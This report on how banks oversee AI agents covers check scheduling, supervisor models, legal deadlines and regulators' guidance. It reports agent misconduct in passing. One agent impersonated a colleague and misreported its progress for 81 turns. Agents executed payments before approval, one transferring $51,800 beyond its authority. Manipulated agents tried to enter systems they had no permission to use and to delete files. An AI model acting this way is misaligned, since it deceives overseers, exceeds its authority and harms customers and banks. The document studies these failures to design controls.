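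Early errors do more damage because later steps build on them. If the dispute agent retrieves the wrong purchase at step 2, it may apply the rules correctly and still write a letter about a charge the customer never disputed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical delay before it became visible was two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident.

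Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who checked after ten of those turns could have prevented the other 71.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

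A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole record for the first error, and the agent then has to repeat everything after it. Checking every step catches errors immediately, but the user spends much of her time approving correct work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least time.

Researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, participants usually checked whether the result was right, read the steps from the beginning to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work.

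The model assigns each step a probability that the agent gets it right, provided all earlier steps were right. It assumes that after an error, the work stays wrong until a person corrects it. This is slightly pessimistic because agents sometimes recover, though in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of runs with a mistake never did. The model also assigns each step a time for confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing it.

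Suppose a person has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first error could occur. The terms are:

- C is the time needed to confirm the result after step j.
- P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, found by multiplying their success rates.
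- V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task, if the person checks at the best points from then on.
- F(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. It equals the probability that the steps from i + 1 to m − 1 are right, multiplied by the probability that step m is wrong.
- D is the time to diagnose the error by inspecting steps i + 1 to m.
- K is the time to tell the agent how to correct step m.
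- R is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step onward. The model includes it because the agent can fail again.

The best next check is the one with the smallest T, which the software finds by working backward. After the second-to-last step, the only choice is to check at the end, so the software calculates the time for that check first. It then moves back one step, compares the possible checks using the times it has already calculated, and repeats this until it reaches the start. It can ignore K because a person has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

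### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step.

If the person has verified four steps, only the last remains. She spends one unit confirming it. With probability 0.15 it is wrong, which adds one unit of diagnosis, one of redoing and another round. The expected time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), or about 1.5 units. If she has verified three steps, a check after step 4 leads to an expected 3.0 units, while waiting until step 5 takes 2.4, so she should wait. The same calculation for the earlier steps gives this schedule:

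| Last step verified | Next check after step | Expected time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, she checks after steps 2 and 5. The first check comes early because the agent has only a 49% chance of getting the first two steps both right. If she finds that step 2 is wrong, only step 1 counts as verified, and her next check comes after step 3. The whole task takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 if she checks every step and 9.7 if she checks only at the end. These totals exclude the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

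Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that when all steps are equally reliable, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/ε), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors can therefore go twice as long between checks. They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, it completed 99 of 100.

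### Would people rather check along the way?

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had eight to 16 steps, and the researchers fixed in advance how long the agent took and where it went wrong. Participants did each kind of task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end.

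The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all of the reduction came from tasks with an early error, where the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by 2% when the error was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error was late.

A bank should expect a smaller saving. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, whereas the invented dispute agent gets one case in a hundred wrong. Participants also spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent, but a bank's reviewer could open another case during the wait. The experiment didn't include a group that checked every step, although simulations suggested that very frequent checks would be slower too.

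The model also assumes that a person who checks always recognizes an error, but people often miss many errors. Even in the researchers' first study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials.

### When the agent can't redo a step

The 13.54% saving applies to simulated work that the agent could redo. On the dispute desk, a schedule designed only to save time would put the check too late. If the desk's 1% error rate is spread evenly over six steps, the agent gets each step right 99.8% of the time. Even if a check took no longer than one of the agent's steps, the square-root rule would give one check about every 24 steps. Since the task has only six steps, the reviewer would check once, after step 6, when the customer already has the letter.

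When a step takes longer to redo, the best places for checks can change. If redoing step 4 in the five-step example takes ten units of time instead of one, the fastest schedule has checks after steps 1, 3 and 5 instead of after steps 2 and 5, so that a person reviews the work immediately before step 4.

That still doesn't prevent an error in step 4 itself, because the model's checks come after a step has run. If nobody can undo the step, R is infinite and the model gives no useful schedule. The bank has to split the step in two, so that the agent drafts the action and then waits for a check before executing it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

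The customer's letter needs such a pause. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as exactly restorable only if, among other things, no outsider has seen or acted on the change. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several agents, treats external emails and payments as unrecoverable. The software does not execute them until agents earlier in the order have committed their work.

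Undoing the agent's own work may not help either. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The misread late-parcel rule is this kind of fault, and the agent will refuse the claim again if the bank sends it back to step 3 with the same manual.

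### Stopping an error or explaining it later

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested checks placed directly before irreversible actions. In the simulated back office of an online retailer, their agents compensated customers for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The supervisors were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

Each supervisor followed 87 recorded runs, 62 that would fail without intervention and 25 that would succeed. Each run paused about 17 times, before every refund, cancellation, email, inventory change or declaration that the task was finished, and the supervisor saw the work so far and the proposed action. The supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

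The researchers then restored the simulation to that point, executed the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times and compared the success rate with that of five runs that continued from the agent's original action. The difference measures how much the intervention helped, because it subtracts the cases in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

Four of the five supervisors also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterward. For each one, they saw the complete run, knew that it had failed, and could replace one action at any step.

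| Model | Gain from later diagnosis | Gain from live intervention | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures later but was the weakest live supervisor. It intervened in all 62 failing runs, but it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other supervisors more often corrected the pending action itself. A bank should therefore test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it to make them. The result doesn't mean that good diagnosticians are generally poor supervisors, because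 the other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference between them.

One late-delivery case shows how much the choice of step matters. The agent issued several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed this failure replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the last refund before the email, and the agent then failed all five attempts, although it had recovered in three of five when the researchers left that refund unchanged.

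False alarms would be a bigger problem on a dispute desk, where nearly every case is correct. The supervisors intervened in 4% to 32% of the successful runs. At those rates, they would interrupt roughly 200 to 1,600 of the desk's 4,950 correct cases a day. This estimate is only a rough guide, because there were just 25 successful runs and a dispute has far fewer than 17 irreversible actions.

### Where to pause a card dispute

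The most useful place to pause on the dispute desk is between steps 3 and 4. By then, the agent should have drafted the credit or refusal, the letter and the file entry, without executing any of them. A reviewer can then check everything in one sitting, including the purchase the agent chose and the date from which it counted. If she rejects the decision, the agent only has to replace drafts.

The reviewer needs to see the exact actions, because an agent can make the right decision and still carry it out wrongly. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on tasks at two simulated banks. In one set of tasks, the models reached an acceptable decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them.

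The reviewer also needs to see the actions together. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents had to credit a customer for two returns and charge processing fees. In 23 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, leaving the customer $344.20 short. A reviewer who checked each credit and fee separately could easily have approved them all, so the agent should pause when every entry is ready but none has posted.

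The agent should pause for the second time between steps 4 and 5. Software can then reconcile the ledger with the letter before the letter goes out instead of afterwards, and call a person only if the two differ.

Pausing earlier, after step 2, makes sense only for cases where the agent often retrieves the wrong records. If a customer has made several similar purchases at the same shop, a clerk could confirm which one she disputes before the agent bases a decision on it. For an ordinary claim with one clear purchase, this extra review would rarely find a mistake. Step 6 doesn't need its own pause, because the reviewer has already seen the draft entry and the bank can correct it later.

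The bank's software has to enforce these pauses, since agents don't always wait. Rupawalla examined 255 attempts in which agents carried out financial actions that required approval. In 31 of them, the agent acted before it had permission. One agent read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. The system that posts credits should therefore reject any credit without a recorded approval for that amount and account.

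## How long may a bank hold an action for review?

An action's deadline limits how long the bank can hold it for review. Suppose a payment must go out by 5 p.m. The customer's order arrives at 3 p.m., the agent takes five minutes to prepare the payment, and the bank's systems take ten minutes to send it. The review can then take up to an hour and 45 minutes, including any time the payment waits in a queue.

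Some deadlines are cut-off times set by the bank or a payment system. Others come from the law, and missing them can cost the bank refunds or damages. These four legal deadlines applied in 2026:

| Action | Time limit | When the clock starts | Can the bank take longer? | If the bank is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment in euros | 10 seconds | When the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour | No | It restores the payer's account |
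| UK electronic transfer | End of the next business day | When the payer's bank receives the order; after the cut-off, the next business day | Until the end of the fourth business day, if it suspects fraud | It refunds the charges and interest the delay causes |
| US investigation of an electronic-transfer error | 10 business days | When the bank receives the customer's notice | Up to 45 or 90 days with a provisional credit; 20 business days for new accounts | It may owe triple damages in serious cases |
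| US notice of a credit decision | 30 days | When the application is complete | Only if the application is incomplete | It may owe actual and punitive damages |

### Ten seconds for a euro payment

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required banks in the euro area to let customers send instant payments since October 9, 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies must accept instant payments from January 9, 2027, and let customers send them from July 9, 2027.

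The ten seconds have to cover the work of two banks. The payer's bank checks that the money is available, reserves it and sends the payment. The recipient's bank credits the account and confirms the credit. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in time, it must immediately return the payer's account to its earlier state.

A person can't review a payment that fast, but software such as the language-model auditor described earlier usually can. Blocking approval and batch sign-off are impossible once the time limit has started, and exception-only escalation works only if the bank rejects the exceptions.

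In sanctions checks, banks used to compare the payer and recipient of each instant payment with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. The software flagged a very large number of payments. Most involved no one on the lists, but banks couldn't confirm that within seconds, so they rejected the payments. The EU responded by requiring banks to compare their own customers with the lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment for these sanctions. A person now has time to investigate a match because no payment is waiting.

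A bank can also have a person review an agent's work before the clock starts. If a customer schedules a payment for Friday at 9 a.m., the clock starts then, even if the bank got the instructions on Wednesday, so the bank has more than a day for the review. The ten-second deadline also doesn't apply to a refund that the bank's agent has only drafted, because nobody has ordered the payment yet.

When a customer submits a batch of payments, the time limit for each payment starts when the bank separates it from the batch. The bank must start separating them immediately and finish as soon as possible, so it can't gain time by leaving the batch unopened. A company that pays 2,000 wages by instant payment therefore can't expect a supervisor at the bank to look through them first.

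### When a UK bank can hold a payment

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a British bank generally has until the end of the next business day to get an electronic payment to the recipient's bank, and one more day if the order is on paper. The bank may set a cut-off toward the end of the day and treat later orders as received on the next business day.

Since October 30, 2024, a bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If the order arrives on a Monday, the hold can last until the end of Friday, but the bank must establish those grounds by the end of Tuesday. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.

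An agent's alert usually won't be enough to justify a hold. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat customers, explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. Many customers have irregular habits, and even those with regular ones sometimes depart from them. The bank needs an objective, factual basis for its suspicion, though it doesn't have to know that there was fraud.

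Suppose a retired customer orders a £9,000 transfer to someone she has never paid. The agent can flag the payment as unusual, but a reviewer needs further evidence, such as a report that criminals have used the recipient's account. The agent could help by collecting this evidence quickly.

The bank may use the hold only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the recipient's bank or the police. Once it establishes that it should send the payment, it must do so. The FCA rules out a policy of waiting until the end of the fourth day. A bank therefore can't use the hold to give busy reviewers more time. It also can't hold a payment because it suspects that its own agent misread the account number, since that would be an error rather than fraud.

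A bank that holds a payment must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs directly because of the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card. This applies even if the bank's suspicion was correct, and whether or not it eventually sends the payment. The bank doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as the profit from an investment the customer couldn't make in time.

The hold also covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, so it doesn't cover card payments that a shop initiates. Larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out of the rules on these holds.

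For incoming payments, the recipient's bank normally has to make the money available immediately. The FCA accepts a delay if releasing the money would break the law on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if the bank can't tell in time whether it would, for reasons outside the bank's control. Having too few reviewers would probably not count.

These rules could change as customers start to use their own agents. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payments initiated by AI agents need different rules.

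### A payment 20 minutes before the cut-off

Suppose a customer of a British bank orders a payment at 4:40 p.m. on a Monday. The bank's cut-off is 5 p.m., and an agent prepares the payment within seconds. A review takes four minutes, but a payment that joins the end of the queue waits 30 minutes for approval. The numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | When the payment can go out | Does it make the cut-off? |
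|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval in order of arrival | 5:10 p.m. | No |
| Blocking approval with urgent payments first | About 4:48 p.m. | Yes |
| Exception-only escalation, no trigger matched | 4:40 p.m. | Yes |
| Batch sign-off after inspecting 50 payments | 5 p.m. at the earliest | Probably not |
| After-the-fact sampling | 4:40 p.m. | Yes |

If reviewers check urgent payments first, the bank can still require approval before execution. A reviewer may need up to four minutes to finish her current case and another four to check the urgent payment. Other payments then wait longer, but their cut-offs may be hours away. This fails if too many customers pay at the last minute. Ten reviewers can check 50 payments in 20 minutes, so if 80 arrive at 4:40 for a 5:00 cut-off, 30 will miss it.

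Batch sign-off fails here because inspecting 50 payments takes the full 20 minutes, leaving no time to collect or release the batch. A supervisor who relied only on automated checks of totals and duplicates could still sign off in time.

Exception-only escalation gets most payments out on time, but a person must still review each flagged payment within 20 minutes. Sampling payments after execution avoids that deadline, but the bank may not get the money back if a payment is wrong.

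Missing the cut-off isn't necessarily unlawful. If the bank received the order on Monday, the money has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of Tuesday, so the bank can finish the review at 5:10 and send the payment on Tuesday morning. That delay may be acceptable for an electricity bill but disastrous for someone who has to pay for a house that afternoon. The bank should ask customers which payments are urgent, or work it out from the purpose of the payment, before it decides which ones can wait.

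The bank could also move its cut-off to 4:30 p.m. An order at 4:40 would then count as Tuesday's, and the legal deadline would move to the end of Wednesday. This would give reviewers more time and customers an honest estimate of when the money will arrive. It would also delay every payment ordered between 4:30 and 5 p.m., including those that nobody needs to review.

Longer opening hours for payment systems may eventually make cut-offs less important. In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* reported that the Bank of England was due to decide whether to open CHAPS, which handles large sterling payments, earlier in the morning. The Bank also planned to consult on running settlement almost around the clock. An earlier opening wouldn't help with a payment at 4:40 p.m., and overnight settlement would help only if reviewers worked at night too.

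### A dispute with ten business days to run

Suppose a customer tells her bank on Monday, March 2, 2026, that she doesn't recognize a debit card payment made in a shop. Under the U.S. Code's *Error resolution*, the bank has ten business days to investigate and report the result, which gives it until Monday, March 16.

If the bank needs longer, it can give her a provisional credit by that date and keep investigating until April 16, 45 days after her notice. Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* that the limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases at the point of sale, so in this case the bank has until May 31. The 90-day limit also applies to transfers initiated abroad and to those within 30 days of the first deposit into an account. For these new accounts, the initial ten business days become 20.

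The provisional credit must cover the full disputed amount, including any interest. The bank may withhold up to $50 if it has reason to believe that someone made an unauthorized transfer and has itself met the rules on customers' liability. It must tell the customer about the credit within two business days and let her spend the money during the investigation.

All four arrangements fit within ten business days. The agent can draft its decision on March 2, and a reviewer can approve it that week. Waiting hours for a large batch to fill makes little difference. Exception-only escalation gives reviewers plenty of time for flagged cases. A bank that samples cases after execution could find and correct a wrong refusal before March 16, although the customer would already have the letter.

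A bank has time to review refusals before they go out, so it has little excuse for checking only a sample. If the customer repeats her complaint after an investigation that followed the rules, they generally don't require the bank to investigate again. When she reports an unauthorized transfer, the bank also has to prove that she authorized it or else correct the error, subject to the limits on her liability. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent has found evidence that the customer made the payment, rather than whether her story is convincing.

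The time limit may start running before the agent identifies a dispute. A customer can give notice orally and doesn't need to use a particular form. If she writes "what is this $81 charge?" and an agent files the message as a general question, the bank may lose days before anyone opens a case. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, advises banks to check that disputes reach the right staff even when they arrive through a teller, a receptionist or a general inbox. It also warns against telling customers to try the merchant first or file a police report. An agent could easily give either instruction at the start of a conversation, before a reviewer sees the case.

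Once the bank determines that there was an error, it has one business day to correct it. If a reviewer agrees with the customer on Thursday, the credit can't wait for a batch the following Wednesday. The bank's procedures should state that an agent's draft isn't the bank's determination. Otherwise, a customer could argue that the one business day started when the agent finished its draft.

A court can award the customer triple damages if the bank didn't provisionally credit her account within ten business days and either didn't investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing the account was correct. The court can also do so if the bank knowingly and willfully rejected her claim when the evidence couldn't reasonably support the rejection.

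The rules for electronic transfers don't cover every case on the invented dispute desk. Their list of errors includes unauthorized and incorrect transfers but not parcels that never arrived. Credit cards also have different deadlines, set by a statute published on govinfo, the US government's document service. The card company must acknowledge a written notice of a billing error within 30 days, unless it has already dealt with the dispute. It must deal with the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. An agent that handles both debit and credit cards therefore has to identify the type of card before it can calculate the deadline.

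### Thirty days for a credit decision

An American bank has 30 days to tell a consumer whether it will lend to her, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The 30 days start when the bank has all the information it normally considers, and mailing the notice on the 30th day is enough. The same limit applies to businesses with annual revenue of $1 million or less. The bank must answer larger businesses within a reasonable time.

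If an application is missing information that the applicant could supply, the bank has 30 days to decide or ask her for it in writing. The request must name the information and give her a reasonable time to provide it. Once she does, the bank must decide and notify her under the usual rules.

The 30-day limit gives the bank plenty of time to approve actions before they are executed, but an agent can still get the starting date wrong. Suppose it wrongly treats a tax return as required from self-employed applicants, when the bank doesn't normally consider one. It marks their applications as incomplete, so the reviewer's screen shows no deadline even though the 30 days have already started. The bank could then miss the deadline for every self-employed applicant.

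An applicant can sue for actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*. In a class action, punitive damages can reach $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A late notice isn't a violation if it results from an inadvertent error, such as a clerical mistake or a computer malfunction, and the bank corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. Errors of legal judgment don't qualify, and it isn't clear whether an agent's misreading of the rules would be treated as one, so a bank shouldn't rely on the exception.

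The CFPB changed other parts of these rules on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programs, but none to the 30-day deadline.

### When nobody decides in time

Software that holds an action needs instructions for what to do if no decision comes. Otherwise, the action may wait until someone notices that it is late. The bank can set the software to refuse the action, release it or send it to someone else.

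Refusing a payment because no reviewer is available is often unlawful. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a British bank may not refuse an authorized payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless making the payment would be unlawful. Those conditions are unlikely to include a reviewer's availability. If the bank does have grounds to refuse, it must notify the customer within the time limit for the payment, give its reasons if possible and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal.

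In the United States, a bank can't reject a claim about an electronic transfer without a reasonable investigation, as Benton points out. A lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, and telling her that the reviewer ran out of time would not explain anything about her finances.

Releasing the action makes sense when the bank can reverse it. A provisional credit, for example, gives the customer her money and the bank more time to investigate. Suppose 500 disputes on the invented desk are still waiting on the ninth business day, with an average of $80 at stake. Provisional credits for all of them would total $40,000. If 80% of the claims are valid, as on the desk as a whole, the bank owes $32,000 of that anyway. It can take back the other $8,000 after investigating, but it must notify the customers and honor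 certain payments from their accounts for five business days without charging overdraft fees.

Automatic release is much riskier for payments the bank can't recover. If software releases every unreviewed payment at 5 p.m., blocking approval gives very little protection on busy days, when reviewers can't finish the queue. A faulty update to an agent may also send many more payments to reviewers, so more would go out unreviewed on the day when errors were most common.

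Sending the action to someone else helps only if that person still has time to decide. The bank therefore needs a time for calling a second reviewer and a final instruction in case she doesn't respond either. Its choices might look like this:

| Action | When to call a second reviewer | If there is still no decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment before a 5 p.m. cut-off | 4:50 p.m. | Hold it overnight, tell the customer and review it first in the morning |
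| UK payment held on suspicion of fraud | Morning of the third business day | A named manager decides on the fourth |
| US debit card dispute | Seventh business day | Post a provisional credit on the ninth |
| US credit application | Day 20 | A named manager decides by day 28 |

The times are examples, but the differences between the actions are deliberate. The dispute can have an automatic fallback because a provisional credit is lawful and reversible. The credit application can't have one, because approval would commit the bank to a loan and refusal requires genuine reasons. The suspicious payment also needs a person's decision, because the right to hold it expires even if the bank hasn't resolved its suspicion.

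The software should record an automatic release as a timeout, not as an approval, so that staff can review the released cases first the next morning, while there may still be time to recall a payment or correct a letter. If it records both the same way, the bank will count cases that reviewers never opened as ones they approved, and will underestimate their catch rate.

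## Which checks do supervisors expect, and who in the bank performs them?

Supervisors mostly let banks choose where in a workflow people check an AI agent's work, but they want a person to approve high-risk actions before execution. They hold the bank responsible for all other actions, however the bank checks them. Much of their guidance on agents is voluntary. The same check can be very effective or almost useless, depending on who in the bank performs it.

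### Six forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed six forms of human oversight in its June 2026 consultation draft. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented dispute desk.

| Form | What people do | Example on the dispute desk |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Reviewers approve all 5,000 cases |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Reviewers see cases with low confidence scores |
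| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors the agent | A second model flags a letter that contradicts the decision |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much the agent may do | A manager lets it post credits up to $500 |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the agent | Clerks take over after a faulty update |
| Contestability | Reconsider an outcome when someone appeals | A customer challenges a late-parcel refusal |

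Human-in-the-loop is the same as blocking approval, and human-on-the-loop is close to exception-only escalation. The list has no equivalent of batch sign-off. The FSB's additional measures include sampling, in the form of periodic spot-checks of generative AI output.

The FSB suggests approving every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, for example in health insurance claims. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it suggests human-in-command. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains why. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so people can't watch every step in real time and may need another AI agent to help. This argument is weaker for a dispute agent that takes six steps and can pause before the fourth.

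The FSB considers oversight meaningful, whatever form a bank picks, only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. On the dispute desk, a reviewer who can't see the promised delivery date lacks the ability to catch a wrongly refused claim for a late parcel. If her manager has to countersign every rejection but no approvals, she has little authority. If the bank measures her only by how many cases she closes, she has an incentive to approve.

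The draft suggests that banks could require two people, rather than one, to approve large payments, or keep agents out of payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. Banks can also give each agent its own identifier, record its intermediate steps, and have staff try to make it break its limits.

A bank can also decide in advance how bad performance must get before it switches to a different form of oversight. Suppose the dispute agent posts credits without approval, and reviewers check 700 random credits a week. If 0.5% of credits are wrong, as is usual for the desk, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in their sample, they will find about three a week. The bank could decide to require approval for all credits once reviewers find eight errors in a week. At the usual error rate, that would happen by chance less than once in two years. If a faulty update raised the error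 rate to 2%, the first full week's sample would have an 87% chance of triggering the switch.

### What changed between June and October

The FSB published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that it contains 12 practices: four on governing AI across the organization and eight on managing it from design to use. The practices are not binding, and banks can adapt them to their size and to the risks of each use. The FSB is concerned about agents. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

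Under the June draft, people would approve high-risk actions, GMA Network reported. The final version adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). An instruction to "escalate risky disputes" would hardly count as a clear trigger, but software can apply a rule like "hold every refusal and every credit above $500", and an examiner can check whether it did.

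In June, the FSB suggested that banks with many agents adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In its final guidance, it dropped this idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

A good record is a weaker reason to reduce review for an agent than for an employee. A manager might check all of a new clerk's work for three months and then only a sample. This makes sense because the clerk is still the same person in the fourth month and will probably ask a colleague if a rule seems odd. An agent may get a new language model overnight and keep its name, permissions and good record. It can also apply a misread rule to every case without checking with anyone.

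### Do supervisors still trust human approval?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, before the FSB published its draft, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before they used AI.

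The evidence on catch rates is a good argument for making a manager responsible for the whole process. Reviewers who check one case at a time can also miss a repeated error, while that manager has a reason to look at the daily totals. But naming a responsible manager won't stop an $81 credit for an $18 purchase from posting, so a person or a system still has to check that credit first.

The FSB's final guidance can be reconciled with this view because it asks for approval when an action meets a risk-based trigger, not for a person to review every output. A bank can follow the guidance and also make one manager responsible for the desk. Some tension remains, because requiring more approvals does little if reviewers approve nearly everything, and the officials' warning applies to high-risk actions too.

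Banks had raised similar doubts in late 2025, when the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the rise of agents challenged the idea of having a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. These were the firms' opinions, not the Bank's, and the firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

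Other supervisors worry more that banks will remove people too quickly. The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the European Union, has been meeting national authorities to make sure that people adequately oversee the processes AI takes over. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European authority's concerns include repetitive work in middle and back offices, which would cover much of what a dispute desk does. In Britain, according to Charltons Quantum, FCA head Nikhil Rathi emphasized that authorized firms remain accountable and that meaningful human oversight is still essential.

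Britain does not plan separate rules for AI. The Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, found that the existing framework remains broadly suitable for now, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The FCA has published guidance instead. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, covers the FCA's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

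A bank that operates in several countries has to satisfy more than one supervisory approach. Participants in the Bank of England's discussions contrasted Britain's principles with the American supervisory letter on model risk, SR 11-7, and the EU's AI Act. They complained that the differences raise costs and keep firms from using the same system across borders. Singapore's voluntary SAFR checkpoint, described earlier, adds another design.

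### What banks asked for

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 organizations and individuals that replied to the June draft. Banks, trade associations and technology companies far outnumber groups such as Better Markets and Finance Watch, which campaign for financial reform.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* supports human approval, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. It recommends that banks consider an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders to decide when an agent must stop. But the bank argues that human review has practical limits, especially when several agents work together, so banks also need automatic controls that act before execution.

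JPMorgan Chase also separates accountability from oversight. Accountability means an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use and its controls. Oversight means monitoring the agent and intervening, which can include approval, alerts, sampling or review after the event. For lower-risk systems, the bank considers periodic spot-checks sufficient. This distinction removes some of the apparent conflict between supervisors, because the dispute department's manager can be accountable for all 5,000 cases even if people approve only 1,000 of them.

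The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group, is more skeptical of manual review and asked the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case (GFMA, 2026). For lower-risk uses, it prefers automated controls, alerts and independent tests to manual steps "that are not value-adding". It also wants supervisors to judge whether oversight works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists.

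That test is sensible, but it is also demanding for banks. A bank would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, because it couldn't defend 5,000 approvals a day or a 2% sample just by showing that the reviews took place.

GFMA also proposed that business units test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line, usually the risk and compliance functions. The idea has some support among supervisors. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk AI. She chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter.

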